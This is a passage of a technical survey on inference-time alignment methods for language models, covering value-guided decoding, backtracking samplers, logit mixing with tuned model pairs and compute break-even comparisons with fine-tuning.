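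The problem with expected values does not arise for such attributes, because the tilt is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for all others. Its average is therefore the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and a perfect classifier would give the exact conditional distribution. FUDGE multiplies the language model's token probabilities by this probability, without an exponential. In practice the classifier makes mistakes, and the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so Yang and Klein do not claim that every output has the attribute. They also combine attributes by adding log-probabilities from separate classifiers, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. For the couplets they used three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

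Controlled Decoding extends the idea to numerical rewards. Its prefix scorer V_θ estimates V(s) = E[r | s], the expected reward when the reference model finishes the text. The method samples each token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z|s)·exp(λ·V_θ(s,z)), where λ corresponds to 1/β. Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train the scorer.

The first, CD-FUDGE, samples whole responses y from the reference model and minimizes

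½ Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − r(x,y))²,

where s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of y. Each prefix has the final reward of one particular completion as its target. Any single target may be far from the average, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of the targets. In the two-token example, prefix b receives the target 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the best prediction is 0.3. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on this loss converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which would compare V_θ with the true expected rewards.

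CD-Q, the second, relies on the fact that the expected reward of a prefix is the average of the expected rewards one token later. It minimizes

½ Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − v_t)², with v_t = Σ_z π_ref(z|s_t)·V_θ(s_t,z),

except at the end of the response, where v_t is the actual reward. During each update the training procedure treats v_t as a fixed number. The responses may come from any source, which spares the developer from sampling the reference model. Training still needs that model's next-token probabilities to compute each target. With this loss, information about the reward has to travel backwards from the end of the text one token at a time, but the targets do not depend on the luck of a single completion. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, the predictions of CD-FUDGE were much noisier than those of CD-Q.

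On pairs of complete responses from a test set about helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers picked the response that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their sampling rule is optimal, but for a tokenwise objective. At each prefix s, the rule maximizes

λ · (E[V(s,z)] − V(s)) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)),

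where the average is over tokens z drawn from the steered policy π. This objective values each choice of token as if the reference model were going to write everything after it. The sampler then steers the next token too, so the assumption stops being true at once. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Controlled Decoding samples from the tilted distribution, which maximizes the sequence-level objective, and the two-token example shows that in general it doesn't. Mudgal and colleagues themselves call the tokenwise formulation more restrictive. With an exact V the method does have a weaker guarantee, a standard result on policy improvement: its expected reward is never below that of the reference model.

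### Letting an aligned model finish the text

If the trouble with expected reward is that the wrong model finishes the text, one can have a better model finish it. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start from the highest expected reward that any policy could earn after a given token. They approximate it with a model that somebody has already fine-tuned, for example with DPO. In direct transfer, the fine-tuning aimed at the same reward that now guides decoding. At each step the method, Transfer Q*, does the following:

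1. Sample k candidate tokens from the aligned model.
2. For each candidate, let the aligned model write a completion, and score the finished text with the reward model.
3. Choose the next token with probability proportional to π_aligned(z|s)·exp(score/α), where α sets the strength of the steering.

Scoring finished text avoids the weakness of ARGS, at the price of k whole completions for every token. The result is still not the soft value. An aligned model that follows the tilted distribution exactly would earn almost 1 after b, and this average leaves out the KL cost of doing so:

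| Value used for steering | After a | After b | Odds when tilting the reference model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, reference model finishes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.4 to 1 for a |
| Soft value | 0.50 | 0.88 | 45 to 1 for b |
| Expected reward, aligned model finishes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 148 to 1 for b |

The soft value always lies between the other two or equals them. Transfer Q* goes further than the last row because it tilts the aligned model instead of the reference model. The aligned model already favours b by 45 to 1, and steering it again with α = 0.1 raises the odds to about 6,600 to 1. The method applies the reward twice, so a user who wants to stay near the reference model must choose a larger α. Chakraborty and colleagues bound both the distance from the reference model and the sub-optimality gap in the direct case.

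Indirect transfer covers a model aligned with some other reward, r_BL. If the available model follows the tilted distribution for r_BL, then the distribution tilted by the target reward r is proportional to

π_aligned(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − r_BL(x,y))/β).

The method can therefore sample completions from the available model and reweight their rewards by the ratio of the two distributions. This ratio can vary enormously. At β = 0.1, raising r − r_BL by 0.5 multiplies a completion's weight by 148. A few rare completions may therefore dominate the average, and the published algorithm draws only one completion per candidate token, which is a weak basis for estimating it.

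### Learning the soft value

In principle, the soft value is as easy to define as a training target as the expected reward. Replacing r with exp(r/β) as the target in the CD-FUDGE loss makes W(s) the minimizer, and β log W(s) is the soft value. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this kind of regression as a common way to obtain approximate values. CD-Q also has a counterpart for the soft value, because W(s) is the average of W(s,z) over next tokens z drawn from the reference model.

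As in estimating Z(x), the obstacle is that rare completions with high rewards can dominate the average. Suppose one completion in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. At β = 0.1 the true W is about 23, but a hundred completions will contain no success about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. If they contain one success, the estimate is 221. Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 are easier to handle, because a scorer that predicts the probability p of success gives the soft value directly, as β log(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)), for any β. But small errors in a small p still matter a great deal at low β.

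*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) instead learns W by comparing the tilted distribution with the reference model. The formula for π_tilt(s) implies that W(s) is proportional to the probability of the prefix s under the tilted distribution divided by its probability under the reference model. A network can estimate such a ratio by learning to distinguish prefixes drawn from the two distributions. The paper's training method, contrastive twist learning, draws on this kind of density-ratio estimation, and the learned estimate is called a "twist function".

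Sequential Monte Carlo then applies the twist function to a group of partial responses. At each step, it extends every response by one token, weights each by the ratio of its new twist value to its old one, and resamples the group in proportion to the weights, so that promising responses are copied and poor ones are dropped. At the last step, it uses the true exp(r/β) in place of the twist. The intermediate twists cancel when the weights are multiplied across steps, so with enough partial responses the result approaches the tilted distribution even if the twist function is inaccurate. However, a poor twist function requires a very large number of partial responses.

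Rohatgi and colleagues also link W to the soft value, which Zhou and colleagues (2025) call the regularized value function in the paper that introduced the method Q#.

### Choosing among short blocks

A prefix scorer can also choose among short stretches of text. In blockwise best-of-K, Mudgal and colleagues sample K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model, keep the one with the highest prefix score, and repeat until the response ends. If one block covers the entire response and the scorer agrees with the reward model on finished text, this is best-of-N with N = K. The user can see the first block after M tokens, whereas best-of-N has to complete all its candidates first.

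Repeated selection moves the output away from the reference model quickly. For a response of L tokens, Mudgal and colleagues use the bound

KL ≤ (log K − (K−1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉,

in which the bracket is the best-of-N formula and ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks. With K = 4 and 128 tokens, blocks of 32 give at most 2.5 nats. Ordinary best-of-N has to draw about 34 responses to reach the same figure by its own formula. Blocks of 8 raise the bound to 10.2 nats, just past the point at which, according to Mudgal and colleagues, policies show significant signs of overfitting. They found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse win rate for a given divergence, and did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, where the savings over best-of-N would disappear.

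Like best-of-N, blockwise selection uses only the ranking of the scores, but expected and soft values can rank the candidates differently. If the first block is a single token and both a and b are among the candidates, the expected-value scorer picks a and the soft-value scorer picks b. Mudgal and colleagues say they did not design the method to solve the sequence-level objective. They defend it with evidence that best-of-N tends to give a good tradeoff between reward and divergence.

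### Steering only some tokens

Unlike the methods so far, which intervene throughout the response, Hu and colleagues' sampler intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. It computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ π_ref(z|s)·log π_ref(z|s), and steers the token with a learned value if the entropy is above a threshold. Otherwise it samples from the reference model. The best threshold was around 1.0 for most models they tried. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.1, so the sampler mostly steers where several continuations are plausible.

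This is partly because steering usually changes nothing when the reference model is confident. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, a rival with the remaining 0.01 needs a value advantage of 4.6β to become equally likely. Hu and colleagues compared entropy with three other ways to choose positions: at random, the first tokens of the response, and tokens at which the model's attention reaches far back in the text. Entropy worked best overall. Steering the first tokens was competitive on harmful prompts, where the opening words largely determine whether the model complies, but did worse on ordinary instructions. Random positions did poorly, so the benefit does not come merely from steering fewer tokens.

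Scores usually peaked when the sampler steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering all of them could make the text worse. With true soft values, applying the exact rule to every token maximizes the sequence-level objective, so the only benefit of skipping tokens would be to save computation. The higher scores from skipping tokens therefore suggest that the values contain errors. Hu and colleagues cite noise in the value model and its conflict with the language model's own distribution.

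Hu and colleagues train their values in a way that makes such errors likely. They use fixed datasets of responses instead of samples from the model being steered, so even a perfect fit would reflect how other sources complete a text. They also replace the CD-FUDGE loss with one that requires only the average of the predictions along a response to match its reward. In their tests, this gave more varied predictions and better steering, whereas the older loss produced nearly the same value at every position after the first few. But the new loss doesn't determine the value of any particular prefix. For example, a network satisfies it perfectly by outputting 0 until the last of T tokens and then T times the reward, so the case for these values is empirical. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later on, and a sampler with this threshold won't steer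 those tokens.

### How value errors grow with length

A value function can be accurate at every prefix and still lead to the wrong distribution over whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a reference model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. The target is text without any c. The exact values make a and b equally likely at every position. If the learned value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise, its error never exceeds 10%, however long the text.

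The sampler nevertheless writes the letter a with probability 0.524 at every position instead of 0.5. Over 100 letters it writes 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a bias that is hard to see against normal variation. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, grows from 0.19 at 100 letters to 0.37 at 400 and 0.98 at 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for an error of ε this distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length, until it reaches a constant.

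The second example has no random error. The tokens are 0 and 1, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The exact rule writes 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the learned value lags one token behind, so it equals the correct value of the text before the latest token. It is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same for every candidate next token, so the sampler reproduces the reference model. Such delays are plausible, since the quality of a step in an argument often becomes clear only when the next step succeeds or fails.

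### Backtracking

The delayed value does contain useful information, but it arrives when the token is already in place. A sampler that can delete tokens can still use it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a sampler, VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats partial responses as nodes of a tree, in which adding a token leads down and deleting one leads up. Let Ŵ be the learned estimate of W. From an unfinished text s, the sampler stays where it is with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to these weights:

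- add the token z: π_ref(z|s)·Ŵ(s,z);
- delete the last token: Ŵ(s).

With exact values, the weights for adding tokens sum to W(s), so the sampler is as likely to delete as to add. If s turns out worse than its value suggested, the weights for adding are smaller and deletion becomes more likely. In the delayed example, when the sampler makes a move in the middle of the text, it deletes 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% of the time after a 1. It therefore removes 0s more often than 1s, even though the values never help it choose which token to add.

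This corrects the distribution because, in the long run, the sampler crosses each link in proportion to its weight, equally often in both directions. The link between s and (s,z) has weight π_ref(s,z)·Ŵ(s,z), where π_ref(s,z) is the reference probability of writing that whole prefix. A finished response has only one link, which leads back up, so the sampler visits the response in proportion to that link's weight. If the sampler uses the true exp(r/β) for finished text, this weight is π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β), which is proportional to the response's probability under the tilted distribution. Errors in the values of unfinished text affect how fast the sampler reaches the correct proportions among finished responses, but do not change those proportions.

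The speed is guaranteed as long as every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Up to logarithmic factors, about H²·(1 + ε)⁴ steps then bring the finished responses as close to the tilted distribution as desired. A run may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating runs until one ends with a complete response raises the total to roughly H³ steps. A known modification reduces this to H², which Rohatgi and colleagues think may be a barrier for algorithms of this kind. For 1,000 tokens, H² is on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary steering.

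A learned value function is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the truth everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for errors that are small only on average, without access to the true final reward, but it is weaker and requires much more computation, with the number of steps growing as H⁵. It ensures only that VGB gives most typical responses of the tilted distribution a probability not too far below the correct one. The error must also be averaged over prefixes from the tilted distribution. Value functions are usually trained on the reference model's own text, but a small average error on that text is not enough for any efficient algorithm.

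The experiments involve short texts with strict requirements, such as balanced brackets, test cases for a small Python function, and 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". To save time, the implementation stops at the first complete response, although the theory does not cover this early stopping. VGB generally matched the target distributions better than ordinary steering, though not on every measure, and in most cases it required more computation. None of the experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences.

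Ordinary steering can avoid the amplification without backtracking if the values are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some reward, even the wrong one. The average of Ŵ(s,z) over the reference model's next tokens then equals Ŵ(s) at every prefix, and the errors cancel along the text, leaving only the error in the final reward. Training a network by regression does not enforce this condition, but values defined by the ratio of two language models' probabilities satisfy it automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why such implicit values seem to steer better than explicitly learned ones.

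## Steering with the probabilities of a second model

A decoding method can score partial text with a separately trained value function, or by comparing the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it was trained from.

### A pair of models as a reward

DPO expresses the reward as β log(π_tilt/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, apply this relation to any fine-tuned model π_tuned and its reference model. Define

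r(x,y) = β log(π_tuned(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

and π_tuned is exactly the tilted distribution for this implicit reward. The pair leaves two things open. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt gives the same tuned model, and so does doubling both the rewards and β. Neither change affects which of two responses to a prompt scores higher.

The relation follows from algebra alone, so it holds even for a model trained only on written demonstrations. It is therefore not evidence that the implicit reward matches what people want, which depends on how well the fine-tuning went.

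The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Berdoz and colleagues show what each term means if the tuned model follows the tilted distribution exactly. When the reward comes only at the end of the response,

log(π_tuned(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) = (V_soft(s,z) − V_soft(s))/β.

A token's log-ratio thus measures how much the token raises the soft value, the quantity that exact steering requires.

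### A small pair steers a large model

Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum. To steer a large untuned model with a small tuned model and its untuned version, add a multiple α of the small models' difference to the large model's logits:

h_large(z) + α·(h_tuned(z) − h_small(z)).

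After the softmax, this is the same as

π_steered(z|s) ∝ π_large(z|s) · (π_tuned(z|s)/π_small(z|s))^α.

Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning uses this rule with α = 1. So does proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues developed around the same time in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024).

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but does not know which one. The large untuned model knows the place but may give the year instead. With invented probabilities for three candidate tokens, the calculation looks like this:

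| Token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned/untuned ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

For α = 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.12, 0.45 and 0.20. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.77, gives the steered probabilities. For α = 2, squaring the ratios before multiplying gives 0.024, 0.675 and 0.40, which sum to 1.099.

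The steered model ranks the correct answer, Paris, highest, although neither the large untuned model nor the small tuned one does. But steering also transfers the small pair's mistaken bias toward Boston. A larger α amplifies both this error and the useful change, and above α ≈ 3.8 Boston becomes more probable than Paris.

Liu, Han and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, a family of open models. They used the 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat model and its untuned version to steer larger untuned models. The results for the 70B model were:

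| Benchmark | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate (%) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses (%) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, informative and true (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

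On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, but this average makes the method look better than it is. On GSM8K, proxy-tuning closed only about 53% of the gap, and on AlpacaFarm the small tuned model alone already came close to the large tuned one. A stricter test is to compare proxy-tuning with the small tuned model, which it beat by 5.5 points on AlpacaFarm and 9 on GSM8K.

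Steering brought no such gain in programming in most cases. On CodexEval, which asks for short Python functions, a 7B model trained on code solved 68.9% of problems within ten attempts, while the 13B model steered by that 7B model solved 65.7%. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in a domain.

As α increased on TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising up to α = 2, the largest value tried, whereas the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. Stronger steering made the model more likely to decline to answer.

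Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning mainly to study which abilities come from which stage of training. They combined large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning, and the reverse, in three model families. Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Steering a large untuned model with a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. These results were scored by GPT-4, whose judgments of whether a response contained a factual error matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time, although Mitchell and colleagues sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the disagreements they checked.

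### Changing β after training

Finding a good value of β for fine-tuning normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by using the reference model itself as the model to be steered. Dividing β by λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ, and the implicit reward gives that factor up to a constant. The tilted distribution for β/λ is therefore

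π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_tuned(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ.

Decoding-time realignment applies the same formula to each token by mixing the logits as λ·h_tuned + (1−λ)·h_ref. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the tuned model. If training used β = 0.1, then λ = 0.5 approximates a model trained with β = 0.2, and λ = 2 approximates one trained with β = 0.05.

To test how well mixtures imitate retraining, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained separate summarization models for values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01 and compared them with mixtures based on the model trained at 0.1. Another language model judged the summaries on 1,000 prompts. The win rates generally agreed, even for λ above 1, and with both methods a β below 0.1 appeared to give better summaries. Developers could therefore use the mixtures to find a promising β and then retrain only at that value.

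Large values of λ degraded the text. In a task of rewriting a list of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray symbols. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which adapts the technique to image generation, also found that images deteriorated as λ rose above 1.

### Why mixing tokens differs from tilting responses

The formula for π_λ is exact for whole responses but generally not for single tokens. The exact next-token probability contains one more factor:

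π_λ(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) · (π_tuned(z|s)/π_ref(z|s))^λ · G(s,z).

Here G(s,z) is the average, over the reference model's completions, of the λ-th power of the tuned/reference probability ratio for the remaining text. Like a soft value, G depends on text the model has not yet written. Decoding-time realignment leaves G out and normalizes over the vocabulary at each step. At λ = 1, G always equals 1, so the method reproduces the tuned model exactly.

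The earlier example, in which token a guarantees a reward of 0.5 and token b offers a 30% chance of 1, shows the error at other strengths. A model tuned perfectly at β = 0.2 gives b odds of 3.7 to 1 over a. To imitate β = 0.1, token mixing with λ = 2 squares these odds, giving 13.8 to 1, but the correct odds are about 45 to 1. Token mixing omits a factor that is 1 after a, where all completions have the same reward, and 3.2 after b. The mixture therefore has a 6.8% probability of starting with token a, instead of 2.2%.

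With λ above 1, token mixing undervalues tokens whose completions vary a lot in reward. With λ between 0 and 1, it overvalues them. Starting from a model tuned at β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 gives odds of 6.7 to 1 for b, but the correct odds at β = 0.2 are 3.7 to 1. The error affects one token in this example, but it can occur at every position in a long response.

Steering a large model with a small pair's log-ratios adds an error even at α = 1. The log-ratios reflect how the small untuned model would complete the text, but the exact rule for the large model depends on how the large model would complete it. If the small model usually fails at a proof that the large one could finish, the pair's log-ratios will be too low for the tokens that begin the proof. Normalizing the probabilities at each token cannot correct this error.

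The comparison with retrained summarization models does not isolate the token-level error, because the retrained models also differ from their ideal tilted distributions. The good agreement shows only that the total effect was small on that task.

### An autoregressive reward model

Subtracting a reference model's scores is unnecessary if the reward itself is a log-probability. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a language model π_r to serve as such a reward, defining

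r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. They call this an autoregressive reward model, because it scores one token at a time given the earlier ones. Training uses the same kind of comparisons as DPO and a loss of the same form, but leaves out the reference model. At each step of generation, the method samples from

π_steered(z|s) ∝ π_base(z|s) · π_r(z|s)^(1/β),

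where π_base is the model being steered. This takes one pass through each of two models, without the extra completions that Transfer Q* needs.

Xu and colleagues prove that rewards for whole responses can be restricted to log-probabilities without loss of generality. Any reward r can be replaced by r minus the logarithm of Σ exp(r), summed over all responses to the prompt. The result is the log-probability of a valid distribution, and since the subtracted term is the same for every response, the tilted distribution does not change.

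Even with this theorem, the next-token rule is only approximate. In this construction, π_r(z|s) depends on the unweighted sum of exp(r) over all completions of the text, whereas the exact rule weights each completion by its probability under the base model. The token-level reward can therefore favour a word because of high-reward continuations that the base model would almost never produce.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GenARM outperformed earlier inference-time methods and matched DPO. A 7B reward model could also guide a 70B language model.

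### Mixing several objectives

Implicit rewards can be added together, so a user can choose a compromise between objectives without retraining. Suppose developers have tuned several models π_i from the same reference model with the same β, each for a different reward r_i. For weights w_i that sum to 1, the tilted distribution for the combined reward Σ w_i·r_i is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i).

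The reference model cancels out. Multi-objective decoding applies this product to each next token, so it has the same kind of token-level error as decoding-time realignment. If the models were tuned with different values of β, the exponents must be rescaled to keep the intended weights.

A product of probabilities favours tokens that are reasonably likely under all the models. With equal weights of 1/2, a token with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01 under two models scores 0.09, less than a token to which both models give 0.10. An average of the probabilities would score the first token 0.41 and the second 0.10.

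Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed their implicit rewards in different proportions. Changing the proportions moved the results smoothly between the two goals. Steering a 70B model with the same mixtures gave better trade-offs between them, again according to GPT-4.

GenARM handles several objectives by training a reward model for each and multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its chosen weight divided by β, so every added objective requires another model at generation time. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single autoregressive reward model for all objectives. *UniARM* (2026) explains that PARM combines preference-specific parameters inside that model according to the user's weights.

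### Alignment-aware decoding

The methods above score tokens partly by their probabilities under the model being steered. Alignment-aware decoding (Berdoz and colleagues) drops these probabilities from the final choice. It uses a DPO-tuned model and the reference model it was trained from. At each step, it keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token under the tuned model, then picks the one with the largest ratio π_tuned(z|s)/π_ref(z|s).

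The filter is essential because the ratio can favor very unlikely tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while one that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has a ratio of 1.5. Without the filter, the method would choose the first token, even though its ratio is probably poorly estimated because the token is rare. Here the filter removes every token with a probability below 0.09.

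With the same filter, decoding-time realignment would make the same choice as λ grows without limit. Alignment-aware decoding thus abandons the tilted distribution and seeks high reward within a set of plausible tokens. Berdoz and colleagues do this to try to remove the biases that the tilted distribution keeps from the reference model. Even with a perfectly tuned model, though, the method doesn't always find the highest reward, because it selects the token with the highest soft value. In the two-token example, that token is a whenever β exceeds about 0.59. The reward is then 0.5, although a response beginning with b could have a reward of 1.

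Berdoz and colleagues trained four models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, on a tenth of the training data from each of six preference datasets. They scored responses with separate reward models, most of them trained on the full training data. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average score in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. It beat best-of-2 and a version of emulated fine-tuning that steers the reference model and is therefore a form of decoding-time realignment.

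Results on other tests were less uniform. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the method usually won, but on one dataset it lost to three of the four alternatives with the smallest model. In a human study with 40 raters and 502 judgments, people preferred it 58.7% of the time to greedy decoding from the DPO model, which always takes the most probable token, and 73.5% of the time to best-of-2. The 58.7% result is a modest margin for a study of this size. The raters also ranked best-of-2 last of the five methods, although the reward model had scored it above greedy decoding for the same 3B model and dataset, so the reward-model scores are an uncertain guide to human preference here.

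In the main experiments, Berdoz and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the advantage shrank, and emulated fine-tuning scored higher in three of twelve comparisons. They suggest that full fine-tuning uses more of the preference signal. Results with models trained by PPO were mixed, and they limit their main claim to models trained on demonstrations and then with DPO.

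The method can also produce data for further training. One round of DPO with its outputs as the preferred responses substantially improved the tuned model, but a second round worsened results on two other datasets.

### Training and access requirements

Pan and colleagues classify methods that combine logits as training-free, but this is true only of the large model being steered. Someone must still train the tuned model or the autoregressive reward model that steers it. These methods save the most training when a suitable small model already exists, or when a single small model can steer several large ones. Steering toward a preference that no available model reflects still requires new training data and a new training run.

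The models must also share a vocabulary, because the rule adds up their scores for the same token, but they need not belong to the same family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. This allowed a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned model.

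Finally, the steering program needs the large model's probabilities for all candidate tokens at every step, which many commercial services don't provide. Liu, Han and colleagues had access to only the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5, and the service could not continue a partly written response. They could therefore steer only single-token answers to multiple-choice questions. They raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5% using a Llama 2 model trained on news articles retrieved for those questions.

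## Compute, latency, access and flexibility compared with fine-tuning

A developer pays for fine-tuning once, and the resulting model costs no more to run than the original. Inference-time alignment needs less preparation, or none if a suitable scorer already exists, but it adds a cost to every response. Which approach uses less compute therefore depends on how many responses the developer expects to generate:

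break-even number = (training cost of fine-tuning − training cost of the scorer) / extra cost per steered response.

Below this number steering is cheaper, and above it fine-tuning is.

### A worked example

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to read or generate one token. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because working out how to change the weights takes twice as much compute as the pass through the model.

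If the language model and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters and responses are 500 tokens long, generating one response takes 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 trillion FLOP, and scoring it takes the same amount. Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 responses, so it uses 32 times as much compute as a fine-tuned model, which generates only one response and doesn't score it.

The alternative is DPO on 60,000 pairs of responses, or 60 million tokens. Each token requires 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 2 more for the reference model, whose probabilities enter the DPO loss. The total is 3.84 × 10^18 FLOP, as much compute as generating 480,000 ordinary responses. Dividing 480,000 by 31 gives a break-even point of about 15,500 responses.

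This assumes that the reward model already exists. Training one on the same pairs would take as much compute as generating 360,000 ordinary responses. DPO would then use only 120,000 responses' worth more, all of it for the reference model, and the break-even point would fall to about 3,900. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the models in the same way, with one additional model called during training for DPO, two for PPO and none for the reward model.

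| N | Extra cost per response (ordinary responses) | Break-even, reward model exists | Break-even, reward model must be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 68,600 | 17,100 |
| 16 | 31 | 15,500 | 3,900 |
| 128 | 255 | 1,900 | 470 |

Model size and response length cancel out if both models are the same size and the training responses are as long as the generated ones. With an existing reward model, the break-even number is 8 × (number of pairs)/(2N − 1). A service that answers one request per second reaches 15,500 responses in just over four hours. A researcher who tries five existing reward models on 1,000 prompts each stays far below the break-even point for each model.

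The break-even point is higher for PPO than for DPO. Generating a response and running the reward model, reference model and value network on it each take about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training the policy and the value network takes about 6 each. The total is 20, compared with 8 for DPO. With 120,000 training responses and one update on each, best-of-16 breaks even with PPO at about 38,700 served responses. Both methods need a reward model, so the comparison leaves out the compute for training it.

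A small scorer changes the result far more. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that developers can often afford to fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion. Training a 7B autoregressive reward model on the 60,000 pairs takes about 3.1 × 10^19 fewer FLOP than DPO on a 70B model. Using the reward model to steer the 70B model adds only 10% to the compute for each response, so the break-even point is about 4.4 million responses.

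These estimates exclude the prompt and the growing compute that attention needs as texts get longer. They also count only one training run, although developers often train several models to find a good β. With five DPO runs and an existing reward model, best-of-16 breaks even at about 77,000 responses instead of 15,500. Measured in GPU time rather than FLOPs, the break-even point would usually be lower, because a GPU generating text one token at a time usually reaches a smaller share of its peak speed than it does in training. Collecting preference data may cost more than any of this computation. The estimates also don't account for differences in response quality between the two methods.

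Pan and colleagues add that fine-tuning can take much less compute with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters still require data and access to the model.

### Cost per response

A prefix scorer that is as large as the language model and runs once per token doubles the compute needed for each response. If the scorer already exists, this approach uses less total compute than DPO until about 480,000 responses, or 120,000 if the developer must first train the scorer on the same preference pairs, using as much compute as an ordinary reward model.

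However, many scorers need more than one call per token. An ordinary reward model reads a text and returns one number, so comparing ten candidate tokens takes ten calls, each with a different token appended. Rashid and colleagues avoid this with a scorer, FaRMA, that reads the text once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They train it to predict the reward of the best possible completion. For summaries of posts on the website Reddit, with 1-billion-parameter models, they measured:

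| Method | Language-model calls per response | Scorer calls per response | Time for 100 responses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | | | 2 |
| DPO or PPO | | | 2 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |

CARDS generates text in segments and scores each whole segment, which reduces calls to the scorer but discards a lot of generated text. Its running time depends on its reward threshold. Rashid and colleagues set this threshold to DPO's average reward and note that a higher one could make CARDS take significantly longer.

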